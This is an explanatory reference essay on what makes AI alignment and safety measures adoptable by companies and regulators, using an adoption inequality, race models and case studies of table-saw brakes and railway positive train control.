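# Which AI alignment proposals could real institutions adopt?

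## What it takes for a safety measure to be adopted

AI alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims that its developers and users intend. Much of this work happens during training, when a developer rewards some behaviour and discourages other behaviour. No training method is fully reliable, so developers also use oversight techniques, in which people or trusted AI systems check what a model does or why. For example, an engineer may have one model read the log of another model's actions, or may look inside the network for signs of deception. Researchers have proposed many methods of both kinds, and most of their papers are about whether a method works.

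Companies may not adopt a safety method that works, because it may cost money, delay a release or make a product slightly worse, while the company that uses it may get only a small part of the benefit. After a May 2026 meeting in Singapore, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries wrote in a consensus document that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. One of their clearest cases is child sexual abuse imagery, where the science is comparatively mature but the field lacks common standards, adoption and safeguards that users cannot easily remove.

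Adopting a safety measure means putting it into regular use and continuing to use it when it becomes burdensome. The second condition matters because a company gives up little when it first promises to use a measure. Adoption is nominal when a company follows the letter of a measure without its protective effect, for example by commissioning an audit but giving the auditors only three days.

### Four questions and four grades

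We can largely predict whether a measure will last by asking who must act, what they gain or lose, how many must act together, and who can check and enforce.

The actor adopting a safety measure may be one frontier developer (a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability), a regulator, or several governments at once. It may gain or lose reputation and time as well as money. The number of actors who must move together matters because each of five competitors, for example, can wait for the other four. Checking matters too, because a company has little outside reason to keep a rule if nobody can detect a breach.

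The answers lead to a grade:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | A single organisation adopts the measure for its own benefit. |
| B | A single organisation can adopt the measure and bear the cost, but nothing outside it makes it continue. |
| C | The measure lasts only if a rule binds rivals too. Existing bodies could check and enforce such a rule, and the measure fails until the rule exists. |
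| D | The measure lasts only if a rule binds rivals too, and no body can yet check or enforce one. The measure fails as things stand. |

The scale is this reference's own. It grades how adoptable a measure is, not whether it works, so a nearly useless measure can get an A and one that would prevent a catastrophe can get a D. A measure graded C lacks a rule that a legislature could pass, while one graded D lacks a way to tell who is breaking the rule, which passing the rule does not create.

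### Earlier ways of judging proposals

Alignment researchers have worried for years that a safe system might lose out to an unsafe one. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, judged each proposal on four criteria. Two concern whether the method works. Outer alignment means that people would like a model that really pursued the training objective, and inner alignment means that training produces a model that pursues it. The other two concern competition. A method has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead, and performance competitiveness if the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do. Training an agent in a rich simulated world might fail on training competitiveness, because such worlds are expensive to run. A system that imitates people consulting one another might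 fail on performance competitiveness, if groups of people cannot reproduce sudden insights. Hubinger also rejected the proposal of doing nothing, which is safe in itself but does not change what everyone else would do by default.

Two months earlier, in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) had distinguished performance, cost and date competitiveness, and argued that which of them matters depends on how AI development unfolds. If one project can suddenly pull far ahead of all others, a system that takes 100 days longer to build loses even if it is twice as capable at half the price. If AI systems instead take over the economy gradually, over decades, a delay of that size hardly matters, and cost and performance determine which designs spread.

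The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of an aligned AI system compared with an unaligned one. Jan Leike, while leading the safety team at OpenAI, divided it into a performance tax, a development tax and a time-to-deployment tax. He proposed measuring the performance tax in computing power. If an aligned model must always write two answers and keep the better one to match its unaligned counterpart, it needs twice the computation, which is a tax of 100%. Most of the development effort, by contrast, does not grow with the size of the model. Leike roughly guessed that the development tax for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, was 5–20% of the cost of developing its base model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which proposes adding synthetic documents to a model's ordinary training data, argues that developers are more likely to implement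 a technique that is simple to add and does little harm to general capabilities.

Even a competitive technique can be inconvenient to use. In a comment, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, offers a simple model in which companies build aligned systems when the pressure to use reliable techniques exceeds the inconvenience of using them. The pressure comes from leaders and employees, among others. To illustrate the inconvenience, Redwood supposes that alignment required writing training code in Haskell, a programming language less prone to bugs than Python. Machine learning isn't fundamentally harder in Haskell, but all the libraries are in Python, so an organisation would be extremely reluctant to switch. A technique may also require skills that a research company lacks, such as managing many human labellers, or require an independent testing team whose warnings managers take seriously.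 On this view, much of applied alignment research consists of making known techniques less inconvenient.

All of these tests take a company's point of view. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, took the regulator's point of view and examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They considered technical feasibility, meaning whether agreed engineering solutions exist, and institutional feasibility, which includes an agency's expertise and its capacity to enforce. They found problems of both kinds with each proposal. Disclosure rules may demand information that nobody can collect, and an agency needs experts to verify what it receives. Registration criteria may not track risk, and an agency has to handle the volume of registrations and deal with evasion. Licensing needs standards that hold across every application of a model, and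 it may entrench the companies already in the market. They judged auditing effective but expensive, provided that somebody can settle the criteria and keep the auditors independent. They set political feasibility aside, so the article does not cover whether a legislature would pass any of these proposals or whether companies would fight them.

### The adoption condition

One inequality brings most of these considerations together. A company that looks only to its own interest adopts a measure when

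b + s + qp > c + d

- b is the private benefit of the measure, such as a more reliable product
- s is the company's own share of the risk that its adoption removes
- q is the chance that someone detects a company that has not adopted
- p is the penalty that follows detection
- c is the direct cost of the measure
- d is the business lost to rivals who do not adopt

Real companies contain people with consciences, but Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were working at OpenAI at the time, also treat companies as if they were driven by profit alone in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They call this a kind of worst case and do not find it plausible themselves. Their reasons for thinking that AI companies have weaker incentives for safety than other manufacturers fit the terms on the left-hand side rather well. Customers cannot judge the safety of a complex model any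 better than passengers can judge aviation software, so they will not pay much extra for safety, and b stays small. Much of the harm falls on people who are neither customers nor shareholders, which keeps s small. Regulators find the risks of a neural network hard to measure, which lowers q. And p is limited because no company can pay out more than it owns, however large the disaster.

In a hypothetical case, four equal companies each decide whether to adopt a safety measure. Adopting it costs a company 3 and brings it a private benefit of 1. Each adoption also reduces the risk that all four share, which is worth 1 to each company, including the adopter. An adopter loses 6 in business if no rival adopts, and nothing if all its rivals do.

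| Penalty and chance of detection | b + s + qp | c + d if all rivals adopt | c + d if no rival adopts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2 | 3 | 9 | No company adopts |
| p = 10, q = 0.2 | 4 | 3 | 9 | Each adopts only if the others do |
| p = 10, q = 0.8 | 10 | 3 | 9 | Each adopts alone |

Without a penalty, the companies face a social dilemma. Each does better by not adopting, even though all would gain if all adopted. If all four adopted, each would get a private benefit of 1 and four units of reduced risk at a cost of 3, for a net gain of 2. A company that held out while the other three adopted would still get three units of reduced risk at no cost, for a net gain of 3, before counting any customers it wins from them.

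A penalty of 10 with a one-in-five chance of detection turns this into an assurance game, in which each company will adopt if it is confident enough that the others will. Suppose a company thinks that its rivals will either all adopt or all refuse. Adopting leaves it 1 better off if they adopt and 5 worse off if they refuse, so it needs to be more than five-sixths (about 83%) sure that they will adopt. If the chance of detection rises to one in two, adopting leaves it 4 better off or 2 worse off, and it needs to be only more than one-third sure. Above a 70% chance of detection, adopting is better whatever its rivals do. Better checking helps even below that level, because it reduces how much companies must trust one another.

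In theory, a heavier fine could have the same effect. If the chance of detection (q) is one in five, the fine would have to exceed 35 before a company adopted the measure alone, nearly four times the 9 that adopting costs it. If q is zero, no fine is large enough, which is the situation grade D describes.

Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: trust that others will cooperate, a large shared gain if everyone does, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small advantage for one that cheats, and a large shared loss if everyone cheats. They add that an assurance game, or stag hunt, is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, because any change to the payoffs that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but not vice versa. So it matters which game AI companies are playing. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for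 language models, matches races for capability to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. That is a sensible default, but the example above shows that the same four companies can play either game, depending on whether anyone is checking.

Older industries offer some evidence that companies adopt safety measures when someone checks on them. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, but they do not compete by dropping safety tests. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and customers make them bear more of the cost of a failure. The same paper compares two schemes of industry self-regulation in the United States. Observers generally rate the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants, above Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, possibly because the nuclear institute,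 unlike Responsible Care, has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the scheme and impose real sanctions.

Customer demand, as well as penalties, can motivate companies to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to its AI model to other firms, which bear costs when the model is unsafe. Those firms will pay more for a safer model, so the provider can profit from investing in safety, and competition among the buying firms generally strengthens this incentive. In the paper's analysis, audits and fines raise safety investment further but cut into profits, which might slow the spread of AI. Subsidies raise both investment and profits, at the taxpayer's expense. These results concern harms that paying customers notice, so they are less reassuring about risks that fall on everyone else.

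### What race models add

The adoption condition takes d, the business lost to rivals, as given. Formal models of technology races show what causes this loss and what increases it.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works safely. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each rival, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

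Suppose first that no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and each extra win is worth its safety level times the enmity, e. But it also raises the risk of disaster by the same small amount in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. The two effects balance when the safety level equals μ/(en). With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one-half and run a 50% risk of disaster, while four teams run a 75% risk. Halving the enmity among the four brings the risk back to 50%.

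Their odder result is that the risk rises from one-half to two-thirds when the two teams learn their own capabilities. A team that knows it is only just ahead has good reason to cut corners. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that this result, which would count against any scheme that relies on openness, depends on the earlier model's assumption that the best score always wins. The 2023 model lets luck play a part, and calls a race decisive when a small lead makes victory much more likely. Decisive races are usually more dangerous. But unless the race is highly decisive, it is safer when rivals know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, because rivals who discover a wide gap compete less hard.

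In their historical cases, both ignorance and knowledge of a rival's capability sped up a race. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built in a hurry; by 1961 it had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviets had four. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed a close race and sped it up. For adoption, the useful distinction is probably between showing rivals how capable a system is and showing them that a safety measure is in place. These models deal with showing capability, whereas the q in the adoption condition requires only showing that the measure is in place, although in practice an inspector may see both.

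The size of the alignment tax also affects a race. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model competitors who divide their computing power between performance and safety, and they vary how quickly the computing power needed for safety grows as performance improves. When it grows quickly, raising the price of computing power for everyone improves safety, because competitors cut performance by more than they cut safety. When it grows slowly, raising the price makes matters worse. A subsidy large enough to put one competitor too far ahead to catch makes disaster very unlikely, but a modest one can backfire by making the race closer. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of the work, offers little support for price changes alone and favours attaching conditions, such as a discount for developers who pass a safety audit. Such a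 discount would raise b for those who adopt, but it too depends on somebody being able to run the audit.

The most recent of these models is in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), written after several heads of American AI companies had come out in favour of slowing down. Two firms choose how fast to advance, and can change speed at any moment, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of that knowledge, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, only racing is stable. If it is intermediate, racing and restraint are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. If it is high, only restraint is stable. These are the same three situations as in the four-company table, except that fear of disaster takes the place of fines. In the model, restraint is also harder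 to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems for a while before release, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds.

Real companies, unlike those in the table, are not identical. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one ahead of the other, that must each either pause work on superintelligence or race and accept a 15% risk of catastrophe. It finds four possible worlds: one in which both race, one in which both pause, one in which the outcome depends on trust, and one in which the leader is frightened enough to pause while the laggard takes the chance to race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found similar behaviour in the laboratory. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a race against an opponent, and those who were behind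 were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's last move. A laboratory game is very different from decision-making in a company, but its results agree with the models that laggards will be the hardest to bring into an agreement. A count of how many companies must act together therefore has to include those in third and fourth place.

### The objection that feasibility changes

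What counts as feasible can change within a week. After a serious accident, a government may be willing to impose rules that its ministers had called unthinkable, so scoring proposals by what is feasible today could steer effort towards timid ones. Writers on AI governance call the underlying problem the usefulness–feasibility tradeoff. One discussion of it compares two standards. Under the stricter one, an outside organisation audits a laboratory every quarter, and the laboratory may not start a large training run without strong evidence that it is safe. Under the looser one, laboratories audit themselves and report what they judge to be dangerous. Companies will prefer the looser standard, and once they have accepted it, pressure for a stricter one may fade. The discussion allows for exceptions, such as cybersecurity, which protects the public and which a selfish company would want anyway.

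There is also technical evidence for this worry. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven alignment techniques against seven conditions under which they might fail. The three techniques that are easiest to add to current training methods share almost all their weaknesses, so combining them gives less protection than it seems to. The two with a high safety tax avoid many of those weaknesses. Dung and Mai stress that their analysis is exploratory, and it rests more on judgement than on experiment. Still, anyone who chose techniques by adoption grade alone would tend to pick ones that fail together.

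This is a good argument against using the grades as a ranking of merit, but a weaker one against recording them, because an incident does not change every term in the adoption condition. In the four-company example, suppose an accident convinces each company that its share of the risk it removes is worth 3 instead of 1. The left-hand side rises from 2 to 4, and the social dilemma becomes an assurance game without any fine. A company would still adopt alone only if that share were worth more than 8. An accident may also give legislators the will to set a large penalty, but it does not directly raise q. If no one could check compliance before the accident, a law passed that week will be hard to enforce. A legislature could put a proposal graded C into force after an accident, but for one graded D, someone needs to build the means of checking compliance beforehand.

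Guha and colleagues argue that rules drawn up in alarm also risk missing the harm they are meant to prevent. They recall the panic over synthetic biology in 2010, when a laboratory announced the first life form to come "out of a computer" and commentators predicted home-made plagues, but the predicted disasters did not happen.

A grade also depends on who adopts the technique. Dung and Mai expect private frontier developers to refuse the high-tax techniques for fear of falling behind, but point out that a publicly funded project would not face the same pressure. For such a project d is close to zero, so it might need only funding to adopt a technique that no company could use alone without losing ground to competitors.

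## Table saws that stop when they touch skin

Older industries have also turned down safety measures that worked, and the American table saw is a well-documented case. A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes wood into it by hand. In 2017 the blades caused about 49,000 injuries in the United States that needed medical treatment, and about one in eleven was an amputation. These figures come from *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), a rule proposed by the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency responsible for household goods. A brake that turns most of these injuries into small cuts has existed since 1999, but the law still does not require it.

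### How the brake works

Stephen Gass, a patent attorney and amateur woodworker with a doctorate in physics, built the first table saw of this kind. His saw puts a small electrical signal on the blade. Dry wood hardly affects the signal, but a human body absorbs some of the charge, so the signal changes as soon as skin touches a tooth. The change releases a spring, which jams an aluminium block into the teeth. The blade stops in less than five milliseconds, according to *Statement Of Commissioner Robert S. Adler on the CPSC Proposed Mandatory Standard* (Adler, 2017). At 4,000 revolutions a minute, an unbraked blade would make a third of a turn in that time. The stopped blade's momentum also pulls it down below the table. Gass tested the prototype on hot dogs and then on his own finger, which needed only a plaster.

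Each stop uses up a brake cartridge, which costs about $95, and usually ruins the blade. SawStop, the company Gass founded with two colleagues, estimates that a stop happens about once in nine years of use. Aluminium and very wet wood also conduct electricity, so the saw has a bypass mode for cutting them. This mode switches off at the next start.

The proposed rule limits how deep the blade may cut and lets manufacturers choose how to meet that limit. In the test, a probe that imitates a finger moves towards the running blade at 1 metre per second, and the blade may cut it no deeper than 3.5 mm. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private body that publishes safety standards, sets the boundary between a simple cut and a complex one at 4 mm below the surface of the skin. CPSC subtracted half a millimetre because the probe has no outer layer of skin. The test speed is demanding, since data from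 Gass suggest that a hand is unlikely to reach the blade at more than 0.37 metres per second. In the agency's tests, SawStop's saw cut the probe to a depth of between 1.5 and 2.8 mm.

### Why no manufacturer bought a licence

Gass first tried to license the idea to existing saw makers. He and his partners showed a prototype at a trade show in August 2000 and asked for a royalty of about 8% of the wholesale price. Most public information about the talks comes from SawStop's later antitrust complaint, which the Fourth Circuit summarised in *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker Inc* (2015). According to SawStop, Ryobi came closest to a deal. In January 2002 it agreed to a royalty of 3%, rising later to between 5% and 8%. SawStop asked Ryobi to correct a minor ambiguity in the agreement, and Ryobi stopped replying. Black & Decker offered 1% if SawStop took on liability for various risks.

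The complaint also alleges that the manufacturers met in October 2001, around the annual meeting of their trade association, the Power Tool Institute, and agreed that either all of them would adopt the brake or none would. It alleges that they then settled on none. The court found this claim plausible enough to go forward. Three years later it ruled that SawStop had sued too late (Justia, *SD3 II, LLC v. Black & Decker*, 2018), so the courts never decided whether the manufacturers had made such an agreement.

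They had reasons to refuse even without one. Delta, one of the largest makers, told Gass that safety doesn't sell (Newsome 2005, *Final Cut*). Table saws probably bring in less than 1% of the biggest manufacturers' revenue, so even a popular safe saw would have made little difference to them. The manufacturers also don't pay for most of the injuries. CPSC estimates that injuries on an average bench saw, the small portable kind, cost $3,503 over the saw's ten-year life. Most of that is users' pain and suffering, and insurers, employers and taxpayers cover part of the rest. In terms of the adoption condition, the private benefit and the company's share of the risk were both small.

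Liability, which ought to penalize manufacturers for not adopting the brake, also gave them a reason to hold back together. Once any company sold a saw with the brake, people injured on ordinary saws, including that company's own older ones, could cite it as proof that a safer design was possible. According to the complaint, a lawyer for one manufacturer noted that if the brake stayed off the market for a while, it might count as infeasible and so matter less in such lawsuits.

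The worry was well founded. SawStop began selling its own saws in November 2004, and a jury later awarded $1.5 million to Carlos Osorio, who had injured his hand on a Ryobi saw. Gass testified that Ryobi could have added the brake for less than $150 (Wheeler, *SawStop Table Saw Litigation*, 2014). An appeals court upheld the award in 2011. Ryobi won a similar case in Illinois the following year, but lost that verdict on appeal. Still, $1.5 million is less than the $2 million to $10 million that the Power Tool Institute expected each manufacturer to spend on redesigning its saws, so an occasional lawsuit on that scale was unlikely to change a manufacturer's mind. Gass put SawStop's own tooling costs at $200,000 for its first large saw and $700,000 for its first bench saw.

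### The blade guard

In April 2003 Gass and others petitioned CPSC to require all table saws to limit injuries in this way. By law, the agency cannot issue such a rule while an industry standard covers the same risk, unless it finds that the standard is inadequate or that companies are unlikely to follow it. UL publishes the standard for table saws, and Gass had asked its technical panel to require the brake. The panel, on which manufacturers have strong influence, rejected the proposal and later chose a better blade guard.

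From January 2010 the standard required a modular guard, with separate barriers over the top and sides of the blade. It also required a riving knife, a curved plate behind the blade that keeps the cut wood from pinching the blade and being thrown back. CPSC estimates that emergency departments treated 30,100 blade injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021, and it found no statistically significant trend in their number, severity or rate per saw.

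A guard works only while it is on the saw, and users take it off to see the blade better or because some cuts require it. *Public Interest Comment on The Consumer Product Safety Commission's Proposed Rule* (Miller and Yarborough, 2017) cites a 2015 survey in which 80% of people who owned a saw with the new guard removed it in certain circumstances. The Power Tool Institute's own review of 299 accidents between 2007 and 2015 found that 35% involved saws with the new guard, and that more than half of those users had removed it before they were hurt.

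One study, CPSC's survey of injuries in 2017, did find that saws without the new guard were about seven times as likely to injure someone. However, it covered a single year, investigators could not identify the type of guard in a fifth of the cases, and careful people may have been more likely to buy newer saws. The national figures also make such a large effect hard to believe. If the old saws were seven times as dangerous, replacing half of them would have cut injuries by about 43%. Saws with the new guard made up most of those in use by 2021, and a fall of that size would have shown up even though the yearly estimates are uncertain by about a fifth either way. A much smaller benefit could have gone undetected.

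Manufacturers fitted a guard that met the standard, and about as many people were injured as before. This is nominal adoption, and it didn't require bad faith. The Fourth Circuit found that SawStop had not plausibly alleged a conspiracy to manipulate the standard. The standard also gave opponents of a rule a reason to wait. Miller and Yarborough argued in 2017 that CPSC had not allowed enough time for the new saws to replace the old ones, which last ten years or more. UL held votes in 2015 and 2016 on adding the brake to its standard. Both failed, and Adler blamed overwhelming opposition from the industry.

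### The proposed rule and the $129 saw

CPSC voted three to two to propose a mandatory rule in 2017, and three to one to propose a revised version in 2023. It expected the 2023 version to prevent or reduce the severity of 49,176 injuries a year, and estimated net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year.

Both figures are generous, because 49,176 is the agency's estimate of all medically treated blade injuries in 2017, and the dollar range is their entire cost, as if the brake would prevent all of it. Elsewhere in the same document, CPSC assumes the brake would prevent 90% of that cost, which would lower the range to about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion. The full effect would also take many years, as people replaced their old saws. Even so, the benefits are several times the estimated costs of $208 million to $401 million a year.

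The difficulty is with the cheapest saws. Bench saws start at $129 and make up 79% of sales. CPSC expected the price of the cheapest to rise to $400 or more, and total sales of table saws to fall by between 17% and 50%. Its estimates of the extra cost of making a bench saw range from $193, based on a SawStop forecast, to $651, based on Power Tool Institute figures. Some of the lightest saws would also become heavier, which matters to builders who carry them between jobs. People who can't afford a new saw might keep an old one, or make the same cut with a more dangerous tool.

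Miller and Yarborough concluded from this that many buyers had decided that safer saws, which had been on sale for over a decade, were not worth the money. Adler had already rejected a similar argument from a fellow commissioner, arguing that buyers do not know the odds of injury and that people underestimate dangers they think they can control. CPSC's figures give this reply some support. They imply about one medically treated injury for every 18 bench saws over a ten-year life, and probably few people choosing a $129 saw would guess a rate that high.

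A company that fitted the brake to its cheapest saw would therefore lose customers to rivals that did not. A rule would remove that disadvantage by requiring the brake on every company's cheapest saw, but it would also force most companies to deal with the patent owner.

### SawStop's patents

Gass had obtained more than 100 patents on the technology by 2016. If SawStop charged its competitors the 8% royalty it had originally asked for, they would pay it an estimated $30 million to $35 million a year. The rule would not have prevented SawStop from charging more, and CPSC has no power to license patents or control prices.

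SawStop's conduct made this objection stronger. Bosch's rival saw, the REAXX, used a small explosive charge to drop the blade below the table without damaging it. Each $100 cartridge worked twice, so the REAXX was cheaper to reset than SawStop's saw. SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission in 2015, and in January 2017 the commission found that Bosch had infringed two patents and barred it from importing or selling the saw. The companies settled in 2018, but Bosch did not bring the saw back to the American market. According to Feldman (2023), *COPF Letter to TTS and SawStop*, the German company TTS, which bought SawStop in 2017, told CPSC in 2019 that it would not work out licence terms while doing so looked futile. Peter Feldman, then a CPSC commissioner, concluded that the company would probably exploit a monopoly if the rule passed.

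In February 2024 SawStop (2024) promised to give up one key patent on the day a rule requiring its competitors to adopt the technology took effect. Without such a rule it would give up nothing, and it would keep its other patents either way. That May it sued Felder over three of those other patents. Felder's saw detects a hand before it touches the blade. Feldman and Dziak (2024), in *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak*, took the lawsuit as proof that SawStop meant to be a gatekeeper.

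Defending a patent is legal, and Gass might never have left his job to build saws if he'd had no prospect of getting one. But the company asking for the rule stood to profit most from it, and it never made a binding offer to license everything a competitor would need on reasonable terms. Such an offer would have answered the monopoly objection, but not the objection about price.

By August 2025 Feldman was acting chairman. CPSC (2025) announced that it would drop the table-saw rule along with several others, and Feldman cited unnecessary costs, reduced competition and unfair advantages for foreign companies. The withdrawal took effect on 29 September 2025, more than 22 years after the petition. Under the Federal Register notice, any future attempt must begin with a new proposal. In *CPSC Abandons Critical Safety Rulemakings, Leaving Consumers at Risk*, the National Consumers League called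 on Congress to require the standard by law, as Congress had done with automatic braking on the railways.

### The four answers and the grade

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who must act? | The 23 companies that supply table saws to the American market, or CPSC, which can bind them all. |
| What do they gain or lose? | A company makes its cheapest saws much dearer, probably pays a competitor for a licence, and weakens its defence in lawsuits over older saws. Most of the benefit goes to users and to those who share the cost of their injuries. |
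| How many must act together? | One company can sell a safer saw at a high price, as SawStop does. For the cheap saws that dominate sales, all of them must move. |
| Who can check and enforce? | CPSC. The test needs only a saw, a probe and a machine to move it, and manufacturers would have to certify that their saws comply. |

The grade is C. SawStop has shown that a company can profit by selling the brake to buyers who will pay for it, but the rest of the market will not adopt it without a rule. CPSC had the legal power to make one and a workable test to enforce it, but it withdrew its proposal.

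## Automatic braking on American railways

American railways also went without a safety device for decades, but in their case Congress eventually required it. Positive train control (PTC) stops a train when its driver fails to. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, first asked for something like it in 1970. The railways finished installing it in December 2020. In that time the NTSB investigated 154 accidents that it believes PTC would have prevented (NTSB, 2021). By February 2019 it had counted 303 deaths and 6,800 injuries in such accidents (CNN, 2019).

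### How the system works

*Positive Train Control* (2013), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, describes the version of automatic braking that most of the network uses. Before a train leaves, a central office sends the train's computer a map of the track, the speed limits and the stretches that the train may enter. On the way, the computer finds its position by satellite and receives radio messages from trackside units about the signals and switches ahead. It continuously recalculates the distance the train needs to stop. The computer first warns the driver, then applies the brakes if the driver hasn't braked by the last point at which the train could stop safely.

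The system also enforces speed limits and keeps trains out of work zones. It does not prevent collisions with cars on level crossings or with people walking on the line, which account for about 95% of deaths on American railways.

In 1922, federal regulators ordered 49 railways to fit automatic stopping devices on some of their lines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*. From 1947 they required such devices, or signals displayed inside the cab, wherever trains ran at 80 miles an hour or more. On many slower lines, safety still depended on the driver seeing and obeying signals.

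In August 1969 two commuter trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, killing four people and injuring 43. NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019) lists this as the first accident the board investigated that train control would have prevented. The following year the board asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, to study whether it could require automatic control where passenger trains have to meet other trains. A columnist in Railway Age has objected that the board only requested a study, and that the request was not about positive train control (PTC). The objection is fair, since work on radio-based systems began only in 1983 and the railways had no finished system to adopt in 1970.

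### Why one railway could not do it alone

American trains often run on other companies' track. GAO counted 16 commuter railways that used track owned by freight companies and nine that used track owned by Amtrak, the national passenger railway. Positive train control (PTC) needs both a computer in the locomotive and equipment beside the track. A commuter railway that fitted PTC to its own trains would depend on the freight company to equip the line, and a freight train without PTC could still run a red signal and hit one of its trains. The companies' systems must also be interoperable, which means that a locomotive must obey the system of whichever company owns the track, without stopping at the boundary.

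In February 1996, a Maryland commuter train running on track owned by the freight company CSX could not stop for a red signal and hit an Amtrak train near Silver Spring (National Transportation Safety Board, *Safety Recommendation*, 1997). Eleven people on the commuter train died. The board asked the Federal Railroad Administration to require positive train control (PTC) on all track that passenger trains use.

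The FRA replied in 1998 that signal-based equipment was expensive, and that passenger operators could not become much safer "absent parallel investments by freight operators". It hoped for cheaper technology and for commitments to act jointly. It also worried that the expense would force passenger railways to cut services, pushing people into more dangerous kinds of travel. The FRA described the coordination problem well but left the railways to solve it.

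The large American and Canadian railways had already tried once, developing a shared radio-based system from 1984 while Burlington Northern built and demonstrated its own. Both efforts ended in 1993 with hardly any public explanation, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Benefits and Costs of Positive Train Control* (2004). Several companies later started again separately, with little concern for whether their systems would work together. The FRA thought a single design would save a good deal of money but knew of no way to get the railways to agree on one.

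The 2004 figures suggest that freight railways would have refused even if they had been certain that everyone else would join. This was therefore probably not an assurance game, in which coordination is the only obstacle and a common standard might be enough. In the most favourable case, the more capable of the two designs that the FRA considered would have cost about $2 billion and earned the railways $202 million a year, a return of about 10%. Counting all the avoided accident costs as theirs would raise that to about 15%, still below the roughly 20% that the FRA estimated railways expected from a voluntary investment. Most of the gains would have gone to their customers and the public, so b in the adoption condition was too small even with d at zero.

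### From Chatsworth to a law in five weeks

On 12 September 2008 a Metrolink commuter train passed a red signal in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, and hit a Union Pacific freight train head-on. The crash killed 25 people, including the commuter train's driver, who had been sending text messages. NTSB investigators named the lack of PTC as a contributing cause. The line had no automatic stopping device, reportedly in part because freight locomotives would have needed the equipment too, a difficulty the FRA had described ten years earlier.

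The Rail Safety Improvement Act became law on 16 October, 34 days after the crash. It gave railways until the end of 2015 to install PTC on main lines with regular passenger services and on busy freight lines that carried chemicals poisonous to inhale. The law let the railways choose the technology but required their systems to work with one another. The seven largest freight railways then settled on the same basic system, which they had not managed to do in the previous 25 years.

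Congress could move so fast because it already had bills to work from. In January 2005 a switch left in the wrong position had sent a freight train into a parked one at Graniteville, South Carolina. The collision released chlorine that killed nine people and forced 5,400 to leave their homes. Over the next two and a half years, six congressional hearings touched on the costs or benefits of PTC, and by 2007 both houses had bills that would have required it in some circumstances. Chatsworth sped up legislation already under way, which matters when judging what the AI incidents of 2026 might lead to.

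The supporters of those bills expected a much lower cost. Soon after the crash, a motion before the board of LA Metro, the county's transport agency, urged support for the bills and cited an estimate of $2.3 billion for 100,000 miles, or $23,000 a mile. The railways spent roughly $15 billion on about 58,000 miles, according to Funk (2023), in *Norfolk Southern's fiery Ohio derailment made railroad safety an issue*. That is about $260,000 a mile, or eleven times the estimate.

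### Why the deadline slipped twice

Many of the parts did not exist when Congress set the deadline. The railways had to develop more than 20 major components, make them work together, and then fit them to 18,000 locomotives and 38,000 trackside units. By the end of 2012 they had installed about a third of the trackside units and had fully equipped less than 1% of the locomotives. The software for the central offices was still unfinished in 2013. Of the four largest freight railways, only BNSF, the successor to Burlington Northern, expected to finish on time, which it attributed to its long experience with PTC before the law passed.

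Other delays came from government. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio, asked the railways to stop building antenna towers that had not gone through environmental review, including notice to Native American tribes. Commuter railways struggled to get radio frequencies in crowded cities, and most had to wait for freight companies or Amtrak to equip the track. The FRA had to certify every system before trains could use it in normal service, and it had ten specialists and one supervisor to review 37 railways' safety plans, which were each likely to be hundreds of pages long.

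In October 2015, two months before the deadline, Congress moved it to the end of 2018. A railway could have up to two more years if it had installed all its equipment and acquired its radio frequencies by then. Congress could hardly have kept the original date, because a regulator can punish one late company, but stopping the trains of most of an industry would do more damage than the delay. The equipment and frequency requirements at least set an intermediate target that an inspector could check.

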